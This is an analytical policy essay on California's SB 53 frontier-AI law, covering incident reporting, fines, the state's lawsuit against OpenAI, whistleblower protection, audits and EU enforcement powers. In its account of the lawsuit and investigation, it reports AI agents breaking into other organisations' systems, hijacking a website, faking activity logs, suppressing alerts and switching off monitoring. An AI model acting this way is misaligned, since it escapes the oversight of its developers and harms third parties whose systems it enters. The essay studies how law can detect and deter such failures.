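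Other incidents took longer to emerge. Mission Local says that in September Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, which nobody had previously disclosed. Mission Local adds that SB 53 did not cover that incident or those at Anthropic and Meta. In November, Reuters reported that AI companies had often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months after they occurred, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

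When California sued OpenAI that month, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". This is a plaintiff's figure, and his quoted statement does not define an incident. Still, he counts the attack among dozens of incidents, while the state's emergency agency thinks that this attack, the most famous of them, did not require a report.

### OpenAI's proposals and the case for a narrow duty

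On 22 August OpenAI's global affairs team called on California to strengthen SB 53. In a LinkedIn post that Engadget quotes, it asked the state to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents", which it defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around internal controls.

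A duty to monitor would fix a weakness in the current law, under which the reporting duty begins only when a developer discovers an incident. A company that never examines its test logs has nothing to report. Careful examination can reveal incidents, as when Anthropic found three break-ins, so the law gives developers a small incentive not to examine their logs.

But the quoted proposal would not change what a developer must report. If legislators also used OpenAI's definition as the trigger for reports, the Hugging Face attack would probably qualify, since the definition requires no injury. The hijacking of the German website might not, if the agents obtained nothing confidential. An incident in which a model deceived only its developer would not qualify, because the definition concerns third parties. The amendment would also have required little change from OpenAI, which had announced four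 days earlier that it had expanded its monitoring.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI had opposed, but the record is less clear. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In August 2025 the company wrote to Newsom to ask for state rules that matched federal and international ones. Diario TI notes that the letter did not name SB 53, and it calls OpenAI's new position a change of emphasis.

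On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents. According to Reuters, the company promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". SB 53, by contrast, requires a developer to report deception only if it demonstrably increases risk. If OpenAI keeps its promise, the public should hear about far more incidents than the Act requires developers to report to the state. But the promise is voluntary and does not cover OpenAI's competitors. California could probably penalise a breach only if the policy formed part of the framework OpenAI designates under SB 53, or if the company made misleading statements about it.

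Cal OES has defended the narrower law. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A sound argument for this is that large AI companies face constant phishing and attempted break-ins, and an agency that received a report of each would struggle to pick out the serious ones.

The worry that an agency would receive too many reports is a weaker argument against reporting the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's proposal concerns a much smaller group of events, in which a developer's model gets past someone else's security. Even if all 80 of Bonta's incidents were of this kind, an emergency agency could read that many reports. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as crashes, because a near miss can expose the same weakness before anyone dies.

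Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack because it gave the state several ways to act. He wrote both bills and was running for Congress at the time, so he had reasons to make this claim, but he was also criticising the limits of his own law.

### What California has done since

California does not seem to have amended the definition. OpenAI made its proposal nine days before the legislature's regular session ended on 31 August. In November, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California's unfinished tasks included making sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of their co-authors has since joined Cal OES.

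The legislature would have to pass another bill to change what counts as an incident under SB 53 or what developers must report. The Department of Technology's annual review covers which models and developers the Act applies to, but not what counts as an incident. Cal OES may write rules to recognise equivalent federal requirements, but the Act does not let it decide what developers must report. Newsom's spokesperson answered critics by telling Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", which is only partly true of incident reporting.

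Cal OES's first annual summary of incidents is due from 1 January 2027. It will cover the critical safety incidents that the agency has reviewed, with the information anonymised and combined. The Act requires Cal OES only to send the summary to the legislature and the governor, although the committee's analysis described it as something the agency would publish. Unless Cal OES changes its mind about the threshold, the summary for the law's first year will leave out the attack on Hugging Face.

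## Penalties and the attorney general's powers

Under SB 53, a large developer that hides a reportable incident or breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, the state led with a much older law that caps fines at $2,500 per violation. But that law also lets a judge order a company to change how it works, which may worry a rich company far more than a fine.

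### The maximum fines

Legislators in California and New York cut their fines before the laws were final. An earlier draft of SB 53 allowed fines of up to $10 million. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The table compares the current maximums with those in the EU's AI Act and in California's Unfair Competition Law, the older law involved in the OpenAI case.

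| Law | Maximum fine | Who can enforce it | Orders to change conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation, depending on severity | Attorney general only | None in the penalty clause |
| RAISE Act as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a later one | Attorney general | Available under New York's general Executive Law against repeated illegal acts |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing |
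| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | Attorney general and some local prosecutors; private plaintiffs can seek court orders but not fines | Yes, from a judge |

In Illinois, too, the attorney general can sue, though no developer owes anything there until 2027.

An American attorney general has to persuade a judge that a company broke the law, but the European Commission investigates, decides and sets the fine itself, and the company can then appeal to the EU's courts. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a developer for withholding information or giving misleading answers, and that fine can reach the same 3% as one for breaking the underlying rules.

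### Would a fine change a release decision?

A developer that is thinking about breaking a rule has little reason to assume that it will pay the maximum. It may never get caught, and the state may fail to prove its case. The number to compare with the gain is therefore the expected penalty:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of proof × fine per violation × number of violations

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to three safety tests before every release, then skips all three to release a model a month early. If the state has a 20% chance of finding out and then a 50% chance of proving it, and a judge imposes the maximum $1 million penalty for each skipped test, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 × $3 million, or $300,000. These probabilities are illustrative, but 20% is probably too high, since the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

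The gain depends on the company's size. The smallest company that can owe this fine has revenue just above $500 million a year, or about $42 million a month. An early release doesn't earn it the whole $42 million, because customers would have gone on paying for the old model anyway. If the new model raises sales by 10%, and half of the extra money is profit, the month is worth

$500 million ÷ 12 × 10% × 50% ≈ $2.1 million,

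or about seven times the expected penalty.

For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the same assumptions give a gain of about $83 million, nearly 280 times the expected penalty. The state would need to bring more than 800 violations, each at the maximum fine, to make skipping the tests a net loss for the developer. The EU's fine rises with revenue. Three per cent of $20 billion is $600 million, so at the same 10% chance of detection and proof the expected penalty is $60 million. That is still less than the $83 million gain, but large enough for the company to take into account.

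According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), an August report found that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. SB 53's maximum fine is about 1/183,000 of those two companies' share.

This calculation understates how well the fine deters some violations. A developer that fails to send California its quarterly summary of internal risks saves a few weeks of staff time and does not release anything sooner. An expected penalty of $100,000 is similar to the cost of that work, so even a modest fear of embarrassment should be enough to make the company file. The fine deters least when a developer has made an expensive promise, such as holding back a model until its safeguards are ready. This is especially true in a close race, because the developer that releases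 first may win customers who stay for years, and the calculation counts only one month of sales.

### What counts as one violation

The expected penalty also depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 does not define. Missing documents are easy to count. A developer that ignored the Act for a year while releasing three models would fail to publish one framework and three transparency reports and fail to send four quarterly summaries. Those eight violations would carry a maximum penalty of $8 million.

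Violations are harder to count when a developer breaks its own promises. If a developer skips three promised tests on each of two models, the state could claim two violations (one for each release) or six (one for each test). It could also try to count each day that each model stays on sale, which after 100 days would mean 200 violations and $200 million in fines. The developer would reply that California's legislators could have written a daily fine, as New York City did in its hiring law, but did not. A court would probably agree with the developer, because the Act already lets the court adjust the fine for severity.

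Courts applying the Unfair Competition Law have sometimes counted violations so that small fines add up to a very large penalty. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had fined the company $1,250, half the maximum, for each misleading communication, and the appeals court accepted roughly 240,000 of them. By contrast, SB 53 penalises a developer that "makes a statement", which suggests one fine for a misleading blog post however many people read it.

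How a judge counts violations could matter as much in the OpenAI case. If the judge counted one violation per defendant for each of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI has admitted, the maximum penalty for the two defendants would be about $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If the judge counted one violation for each of a million misled Californians, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. A judge would be unlikely to go that far, but OpenAI's lawyers cannot rule out a large penalty in advance.

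### Reputation and discovery

A developer that loses in court also suffers in ways that don't depend on the fine. Engineers may leave, and cautious customers may choose a rival. Publicly traded companies have more to lose, because they must tell investors about significant lawsuits and may face claims from shareholders if they mislead them. Anthropic is preparing to go public. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which a group of nonprofits filed against five AI developers on 12 November, quotes the amended registration statement that Anthropic had filed two days earlier. In that statement, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. An investor who has read that warning would probably take a proven breach of a safety law seriously,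 even if the fine was trivial.

The evidence that reputation restrains developers is weak, though. In February OpenAI was publicly accused of breaking SB 53, and in July it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but it still released its flagship model in September.

Discovery is probably the more serious threat. In this stage of a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath. In a case about skipped tests, the state could ask for the test logs and the messages in which managers decided to go ahead. Some of that material could help other plaintiffs. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users, and that the company faces more than 30 suits over a mass shooting in British Columbia. Judges can keep trade secrets out of the public record,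 and a company can avoid most of discovery by settling early. But the state can ask for more in a settlement than it could win in fines.

### California's case against OpenAI

In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena. Almost seven weeks later, he filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC, and up to 100 others whom the state may name later. Reuters calls it the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

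The first claim is unfair competition, under a law that bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The complaint says that OpenAI removes protections from its models while experimenting with them, although it had assured the public that it kept these tests under strict control and constant oversight. The office also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs for weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later.

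The office also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. If those policies are part of the framework that OpenAI designated under SB 53, the same facts could support a claim under that Act.

The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with a whole community. People usually associate it with polluted rivers and blocked roads. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a connected computer. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the state's argument that this potential harm outweighs the social value of such tests. Nuisance law has been used against a dangerous product in California before. In 2019 three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a claim that they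 or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing of its dangers. That case had begun in 2000, so a nuisance claim can lead to a large settlement but take many years.

The figure of 80 incidents that Bonta gave when he announced the suit came from OpenAI, which, according to the complaint, admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state did not need SB 53's incident reports to get the number, and Cal OES had already concluded that the best-known of these incidents did not have to be reported. California seems to have learned more about OpenAI's losses of control from an ordinary investigation than from the reporting duty.

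The investigation also led to a dispute over how much information OpenAI had to provide. The office says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and instead sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson 2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. It may have had defensible reasons for holding back, such as protecting victims whose systems still have the same weaknesses. If the state's account is right, however, OpenAI was more reluctant to share information than the size of any likely fine would explain. If a company resists a subpoena, the state has to ask a judge to enforce it. By suing, the state gained the right to discovery.

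The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI would have to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. The state also wants OpenAI to give back money it gained through unfair competition, surrender profits from the alleged misconduct and pay the $2,500 penalties. An order on testing would regulate OpenAI's conduct directly, which California's legislature chose not to do in SB 53.

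OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singled the company out. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Failures at other labs would not normally excuse OpenAI, but they could make it harder for the state to show that the company's testing was unusually careless.

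Much will probably depend on whether OpenAI should have seen the attack coming. The company called it "unprecedented", while the state calls it "entirely foreseeable" and points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI could answer that its general warnings don't mean it should have foreseen hundreds of its own agents cooperating in an attack.

### What the older law can reach

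The Unfair Competition Law covers conduct that SB 53 does not. It has no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the false statements it covers are not limited to those about catastrophic risk. Under its ban on fraudulent practices, the state must show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone, so the law has no direct equivalent to SB 53's good-faith exemption.

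It also weakens the protection developers get from keeping two sets of promises, because a company can mislead people with a voluntary policy, a blog post or an interview. The clause at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute could therefore still matter in court, even though OpenAI has left it out of the document it designates for California. Vague promises remain safer for developers than precise ones, since a judge may dismiss "robust safeguards" as a boast nobody relies on, while "constant oversight" is easier to prove false.

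The Unfair Competition Law can discourage transparency because plaintiffs can use developers' disclosures against them. The Associated Press reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that internal agents could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and a research report a month later which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The nonprofits build their case on warnings from the companies' leaders, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to publish less. SB 53 limits that response slightly by requiring large developers to publish some information.

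California's Unfair Competition Law can also provide a remedy when a disclosure law has none. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that AB 2013, the state's law on disclosing training data, has no enforcement clause and that the state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law. The state could do the same with SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a practice that breaks another statute as unlawful. The attorney general could then seek a court order, and perhaps pursue smaller frontier developers, which owe no fine under SB 53.

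California may already be relying on a breach of SB 53 in its complaint against OpenAI. The title page does not cite the Act, but a plaintiff can rely on a breach of it in an unfair competition claim without listing the Act there.

Private plaintiffs can also use the law, but they must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, which is difficult for a group whose complaint is about a future catastrophe. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, and they ask only for a court order. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's fine, but the penalty clause does not expressly stop others from citing a breach of the Act in a suit like this one. No court appears to have decided whether they may.

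### Enforcement under SB 53 itself

No enforcement action under SB 53's own penalty clause appears to have become public by 4 December 2026, eleven months after the Act took effect. The attorney general's office has been preparing to enforce the state's AI laws, and Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". When he served the subpoena on OpenAI, his office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

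There may be no cases because developers are complying, or because their frameworks commit them to so little that they are hard to violate. Investigations also take time, and an office with limited staff may prefer to work on cases under a law that allows court orders as well as fines. The choice of law in the OpenAI case best fits that last explanation, but one case is weak evidence. No court has ruled on how to count violations under SB 53 or on how vague a framework can be and still be a "compliant document", so no ruling contradicts what a developer's lawyers advise on either question.

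## Outside checks by whistleblowers, auditors and regulators

California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework or misleading the public, but SB 53 includes no routine check on whether developers do what they say. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicts that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. Illinois will require yearly audits starting in 2028, and the European Union has a regulator that can demand access to a model and test it.

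### What an employee may report

A developer's staff see more than any outsider. Someone on the testing team knows which result a manager dropped from a report, and may have the manager's message about dropping it. Whistleblowing costs the state almost nothing, because the burden falls on the employee, who risks losing a job and perhaps a career.

SB 53 tries to reduce that risk by adding a chapter to California's Labor Code. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer may not punish a *covered employee* for reporting a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The developer also may not use a contract to prevent the report. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer has violated the Act's disclosure duties, or that its activities pose a specific and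 substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The chapter does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist. It also doesn't list Cal OES as a recipient of protected reports, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report lawbreaking to any government agency.

An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the report. A judge can order temporary protection while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. A developer that loses may have to pay the employee's legal fees.

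Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except those whom a report accuses. This channel may constrain developers more than the right to sue does, because a developer accused of a false statement would struggle to claim good faith if a tester's written warning had reached the directors a few weeks earlier.

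### Who counts as a covered employee

The Act defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". In the case of the developer that left a novice study out of its transparency report, the scientist who ran the study is clearly covered. A software engineer who happened to see the manager's message probably isn't, and neither is a contractor who graded the novices' laboratory plans.

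The engineer still has some protection. SB 53 expressly preserves the general whistleblower law for employees outside its definition of a covered employee, so she can report the omission if she reasonably believes that it broke the Act. But if the developer's framework is so vague that the omission was lawful, she has only a danger to report, and SB 53 protects employees who report a danger only if they are covered. A vague framework therefore makes it riskier for most of the staff to complain and makes the developer harder to sue.

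The new chapter's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists their removal among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom that compared the drafts, reports that earlier versions also covered board members and corporate officers, and that legislators narrowed the definition of who is protected between 2 and 5 September 2025. It also reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Independent researchers who test a model before its release are not covered either, although the developer must describe their involvement in its transparency report.

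This went against the advice that Newsom had commissioned. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees, as the Public Press points out. The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered contractors and advisers.

Illinois copied California's definition but also lets employees report to its emergency management agency. The Illinois General Assembly's text omits California's rules on the burden of proof and lawyers' fees and bars private lawsuits under the Act, so an Illinois employee who suffers retaliation would presumably have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act. New York dropped its special protection, but its employees may be better off because the state's general law protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" and, since 2022,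 has covered former employees and many independent contractors.

### Is the protection illusory?

The Public Press argues that SB 53 only appears to protect whistleblowers, because it covers employees only if the problem they report has already killed or injured someone, or if they correctly predict a catastrophe. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". By contrast, the Public Press says, federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect any employee or contractor who reports a hazard, even if no one has been hurt.

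The Act's text protects employees who report a danger before it causes harm, not only afterwards, as Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the Public Press he thought it did. A covered employee may report a danger resulting from a "foreseeable and material risk", and she needs reasonable cause for her belief, not proof. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but the Labor Code chapter uses that term to define who is covered, not what they may report. An employee can also report a violation without showing any danger, such as the company's failure to send Cal OES its summary of internal risks.

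The critics' objection about scale is stronger, because the Act covers a danger only if it comes from a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Suppose a tester at OpenAI had worried in June that the company's agents might break into another firm's servers. To be sure of protection, she would have had to believe that a break-in could lead to a disaster on that scale, or that her employer was already violating the Act. She would have had to make that legal judgement before speaking, probably without a lawyer. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired as co-lead of its Ethical AI team, described the whistleblower's position to a Senate hearing in 2024: "it's you and you alone against a company making a ton of money."

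Staff can also face financial pressure to stay quiet. William Saunders, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the same hearing that departing staff stood to lose their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. The Public Press objects that SB 53 doesn't address companies taking back equity. The Act's ban on contracts that prevent protected reports would probably stop a developer from using such an agreement against a covered employee who went to the attorney general. It wouldn't protect public criticism, and the Act doesn't specify whether former staff count as employees.

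Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrow definition to the Public Press. He said that giving too many people these protections would lead to more unfair use of them, and that the sponsors took seriously the companies' wish to protect trade secrets. The trade-secret argument is weak because SB 53 protects reports to officials and superiors, not leaks, and exempts covered employees' reports from the public records law. Adding contractors would not have made trade secrets public. It might have led to more lawsuits from people whom a developer had dismissed for other reasons, and legislators could reasonably have considered that risk.

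The attorney general must produce anonymised summaries of employees' reports starting on 1 January 2027. Until then, the public has no official count of how often employees have used the new protection.

### Illinois's annual audit

Annual audits provide a check that doesn't depend on something going wrong and an employee being brave enough to report it. Illinois's SB 315 requires a large developer to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Act. Section 10 covers the duty to publish and follow a framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal risk and the ban on false statements. The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the developer's reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff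 responsible for the framework have real authority.

Section 10 does not include the duty to report incidents or the protection of whistleblowers, so an auditor could give a clean report to a developer that had hidden a critical safety incident, unless the framework promised to report it. The auditor also does not judge whether a framework is any good. If a framework says that no model will take a hacking test on a machine connected to the internet, the auditor can find every exception in the network records. But if it says that the company "may" consult outside experts, as OpenAI's does, the auditor will find that the company complied even if it consulted nobody.

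The assessment of internal controls goes further, because an auditor could report that nobody at the company has the power to stop a release, even if the framework never promised that anyone would have it. Most of the frameworks that SaferAI scored were weak on internal audit, so the public may learn the most from this part of the report.

The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy, and the Act still allows the redactions if they ask to see the report. The permitted grounds for redaction are the same as California's, and the developer decides when they apply. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, so the attorney general could probably obtain it with a subpoena.

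The audit therefore raises the chance of detection, which was the weakest term in the calculation of the expected penalty. Take the developer that skips three promised tests to release a model a month early. If an audit raised the chance of detection from 20% to 80%, and a written finding raised the chance of proof from 50% to 90%, the figures would look quite different. Illinois allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so three skipped tests could cost $7 million if a court treated the second and third as later violations. The expected penalty would be

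0.8 × 0.9 × $7 million ≈ $5 million,

compared with $300,000 before. The probabilities are again only illustrative. Five million dollars is more than the $2.1 million that the smallest covered developer stood to gain from the early release, but small beside the $83 million at stake for a developer with revenue of $20 billion. For the bigger company, the published finding would probably matter more than the fine.

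None of this will happen before 2028, and the Act sets no date by which an auditor must finish.

### How much an auditor needs to see

SB 315 gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't specify whether "materials" includes the model itself.

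Goyal and colleagues tested this by simulating audits. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how much of the model a probe could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. Access ranged from the model's final answer alone, to the probabilities behind that answer, to the internal activations (the numbers passed between the model's layers). The researchers then looked for combinations that gave equally accurate audits. If a probe with little access and many queries did as well as one with much access and few queries, an auditor could accept one combination in place of the other.

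They tried three tasks:

- In a fairness audit, the probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and a larger probe helped more than a view of the model's insides.
- In a test for manipulation, the probe had to tell whether the developer had reported the model's real response to a query or swapped in its response to something else. Here access was decisive.
- In a test for lying, using four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, the first step inside the model was crucial and further steps added little. When the probes met kinds of lies they had not trained on, deeper access did not always help.

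The results are suggestive at best for frontier models. The first two tasks used small classifiers the researchers had built, and training a probe required them to know the right answers in advance, which a real auditor would not. But the pattern makes sense, because an auditor who trusts the developer to provide honest evidence can learn a lot from documents and queries. An auditor who suspects the developer of substituting evidence needs to inspect the model's internals, and that is when the developer has most reason to refuse.

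The investigation of OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face shows how little access a developer can grant when no law sets a minimum. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research allowed six days, seven questions and no queries to the main model involved. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so it left out how OpenAI handled the disclosure afterwards. Goyal and colleagues describe it as the only external investigation of the breach.

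The investigation was still useful because it revealed the faked activity logs. But investigators limited to seven questions can't pursue something unexpected that falls outside them. An auditor under SB 315 would have a legal right to the necessary materials and no fixed list of questions, but its job would be to check whether OpenAI had followed its framework, not to find out why the attack happened.

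Seth and Sankarapu think that the problem extends beyond any one agreement. They compared the access that safety claims in 21 AI governance instruments assume with the access independent testers usually get. They rated the EU's AI Act amber, meaning that better access arrangements could close the gap, and SB 53 red, meaning that current tools in wide use could not. The red rating depends partly on interpretation, since SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage loss of control, not to prove that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu argue more persuasively that laws should limit reliance on behavioural tests and that developers should let outside testers examine models' internal workings before release. They cite an experiment in which tools for examining those workings caught 95 to 99% of a model's deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones, though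 independent testers rarely get the access they would need to repeat it.

Evaluators who work inside a company see more, but they also depend more on its goodwill. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of these "embedded" evaluators with a larger group of outside auditors who are more independent but see less. Illinois could end up with something in between, since its auditors may have to read the developer's materials on its premises.

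### The client pays the auditor

In Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor. SB 315 forbids either to have a financial interest in the other, and it forbids the developer to make payment depend on the result. But the developer can still hire a more lenient firm the following year, so an auditor that wants to keep a client worth millions has a reason to be lenient. The Act also doesn't stop a developer from having several firms carry out trial reviews and then appointing the most lenient one.

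The best evidence on this problem comes from a field experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and three other economists published in 2013. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution. The auditors had been able to report accurately before, but had little reason to while the factories hired and paid them.

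Illinois could copy much of this. It already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act, so it could collect audit fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself. That would need an amendment, because SB 315 requires the developer to retain the third-party auditor. Random assignment would also be harder with so few candidates, since the auditor must have technical experts in the safety of frontier models, and many of those experts work for the developers, have worked for them, or hope to.

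California has instead tried to improve the supply of auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney) calls the first framework of its kind in the nation. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also develop procedures for suspending or terminating those that misrepresent themselves or have conflicts of interest. Clients may pay a designated organisation at market rates, but again the fee can't depend on the result.

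SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organisations. The organisations must report every year on their methods and on changes to their funding and governance, but not on what they found at their clients. The main incentive to hire one is that an audit that met the state's standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A developer facing dozens of lawsuits may well want that evidence, but SB 813 doesn't make the developer publish a bad result. The same weakness let employers in New York City keep unflattering bias audits to themselves.

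Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Illinois has no process for vetting the auditors it requires developers to hire, so developers there may end up choosing from California's registry.

### What state regulators can demand

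A regulator has no client to please and can in principle compel answers. SB 53, however, gives Cal OES no power to inspect a company, demand a document or test a model. If a developer's summary of internal risk is a single paragraph, Cal OES can ask for more, but the Act does not oblige the developer to answer.

In practice, California's attorney general does the checking, as when Bonta's office got OpenAI to admit its losses of control. But an investigation starts with a suspicion, which in this case came from an attack on a well-known company. Developers whose failures don't make the news are much less likely to be investigated.

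New York's office in the Department of Financial Services has more discretion. Large developers fund it through fees that the state sets, so paying for supervision doesn't let them choose their supervisor. The office can add reporting and publication requirements, which could let readers compare developers on a common measure, something all three laws lack. For example, it could require every large developer to report results on the same tests in the same format, or to say how many hours outside evaluators spent with a model and what access they had.

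The office's power to check the answers is less clear. A rule requiring developers to publish an independent audit would look like a publication requirement, but legislators deleted an audit requirement from the Act before it took effect, and a court might not let an agency restore it. The office would almost certainly need a new statute to test models. It also needs staff who can understand what it receives, and it announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026. A state department that supervises banks and insurers has experience examining reluctant companies, but probably few of its examiners have worked on frontier models.

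### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has the powers that the American states lack. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it can demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the interface customers use or by other technical means, including the source code, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

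The Commission can also decide that a developer's safety measures are inadequate. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so describing an approach and following it is not enough by itself. Developers that refuse to sign the Code of Practice, as Meta did in 2025, have to show by other means that their measures are adequate. If the Commission disagrees, it can request changes. California's attorney general can check whether OpenAI followed its framework, but not whether the framework is adequate.

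These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a compulsory evaluation of a general-purpose model in the first four months. That is weak evidence about how the AI Office is behaving, because it can request information and negotiate changes in private, and a regulator would normally try both first.

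The EU's powers may also strengthen California's law, because OpenAI uses the same framework for both jurisdictions. If the AI Office persuaded the company to replace "appropriate measures" in that framework with a specific list, California's attorney general could enforce the list too. OpenAI could avoid this by writing separate frameworks, but it would then have to explain to Californians why theirs was weaker.

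### What California could do under its present law

In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues set out the choices California faces in implementing SB 53 and the gaps it will have to fill afterwards. Officials already have the power to do some of this work. The table divides it according to the text of SB 53 and SB 813.

| Issue raised in the Carnegie report | What officials can do now | What needs a new law |
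|---|---|---|
| Which companies the Act should cover | The Department of Technology can recommend new definitions | Changing the definitions |
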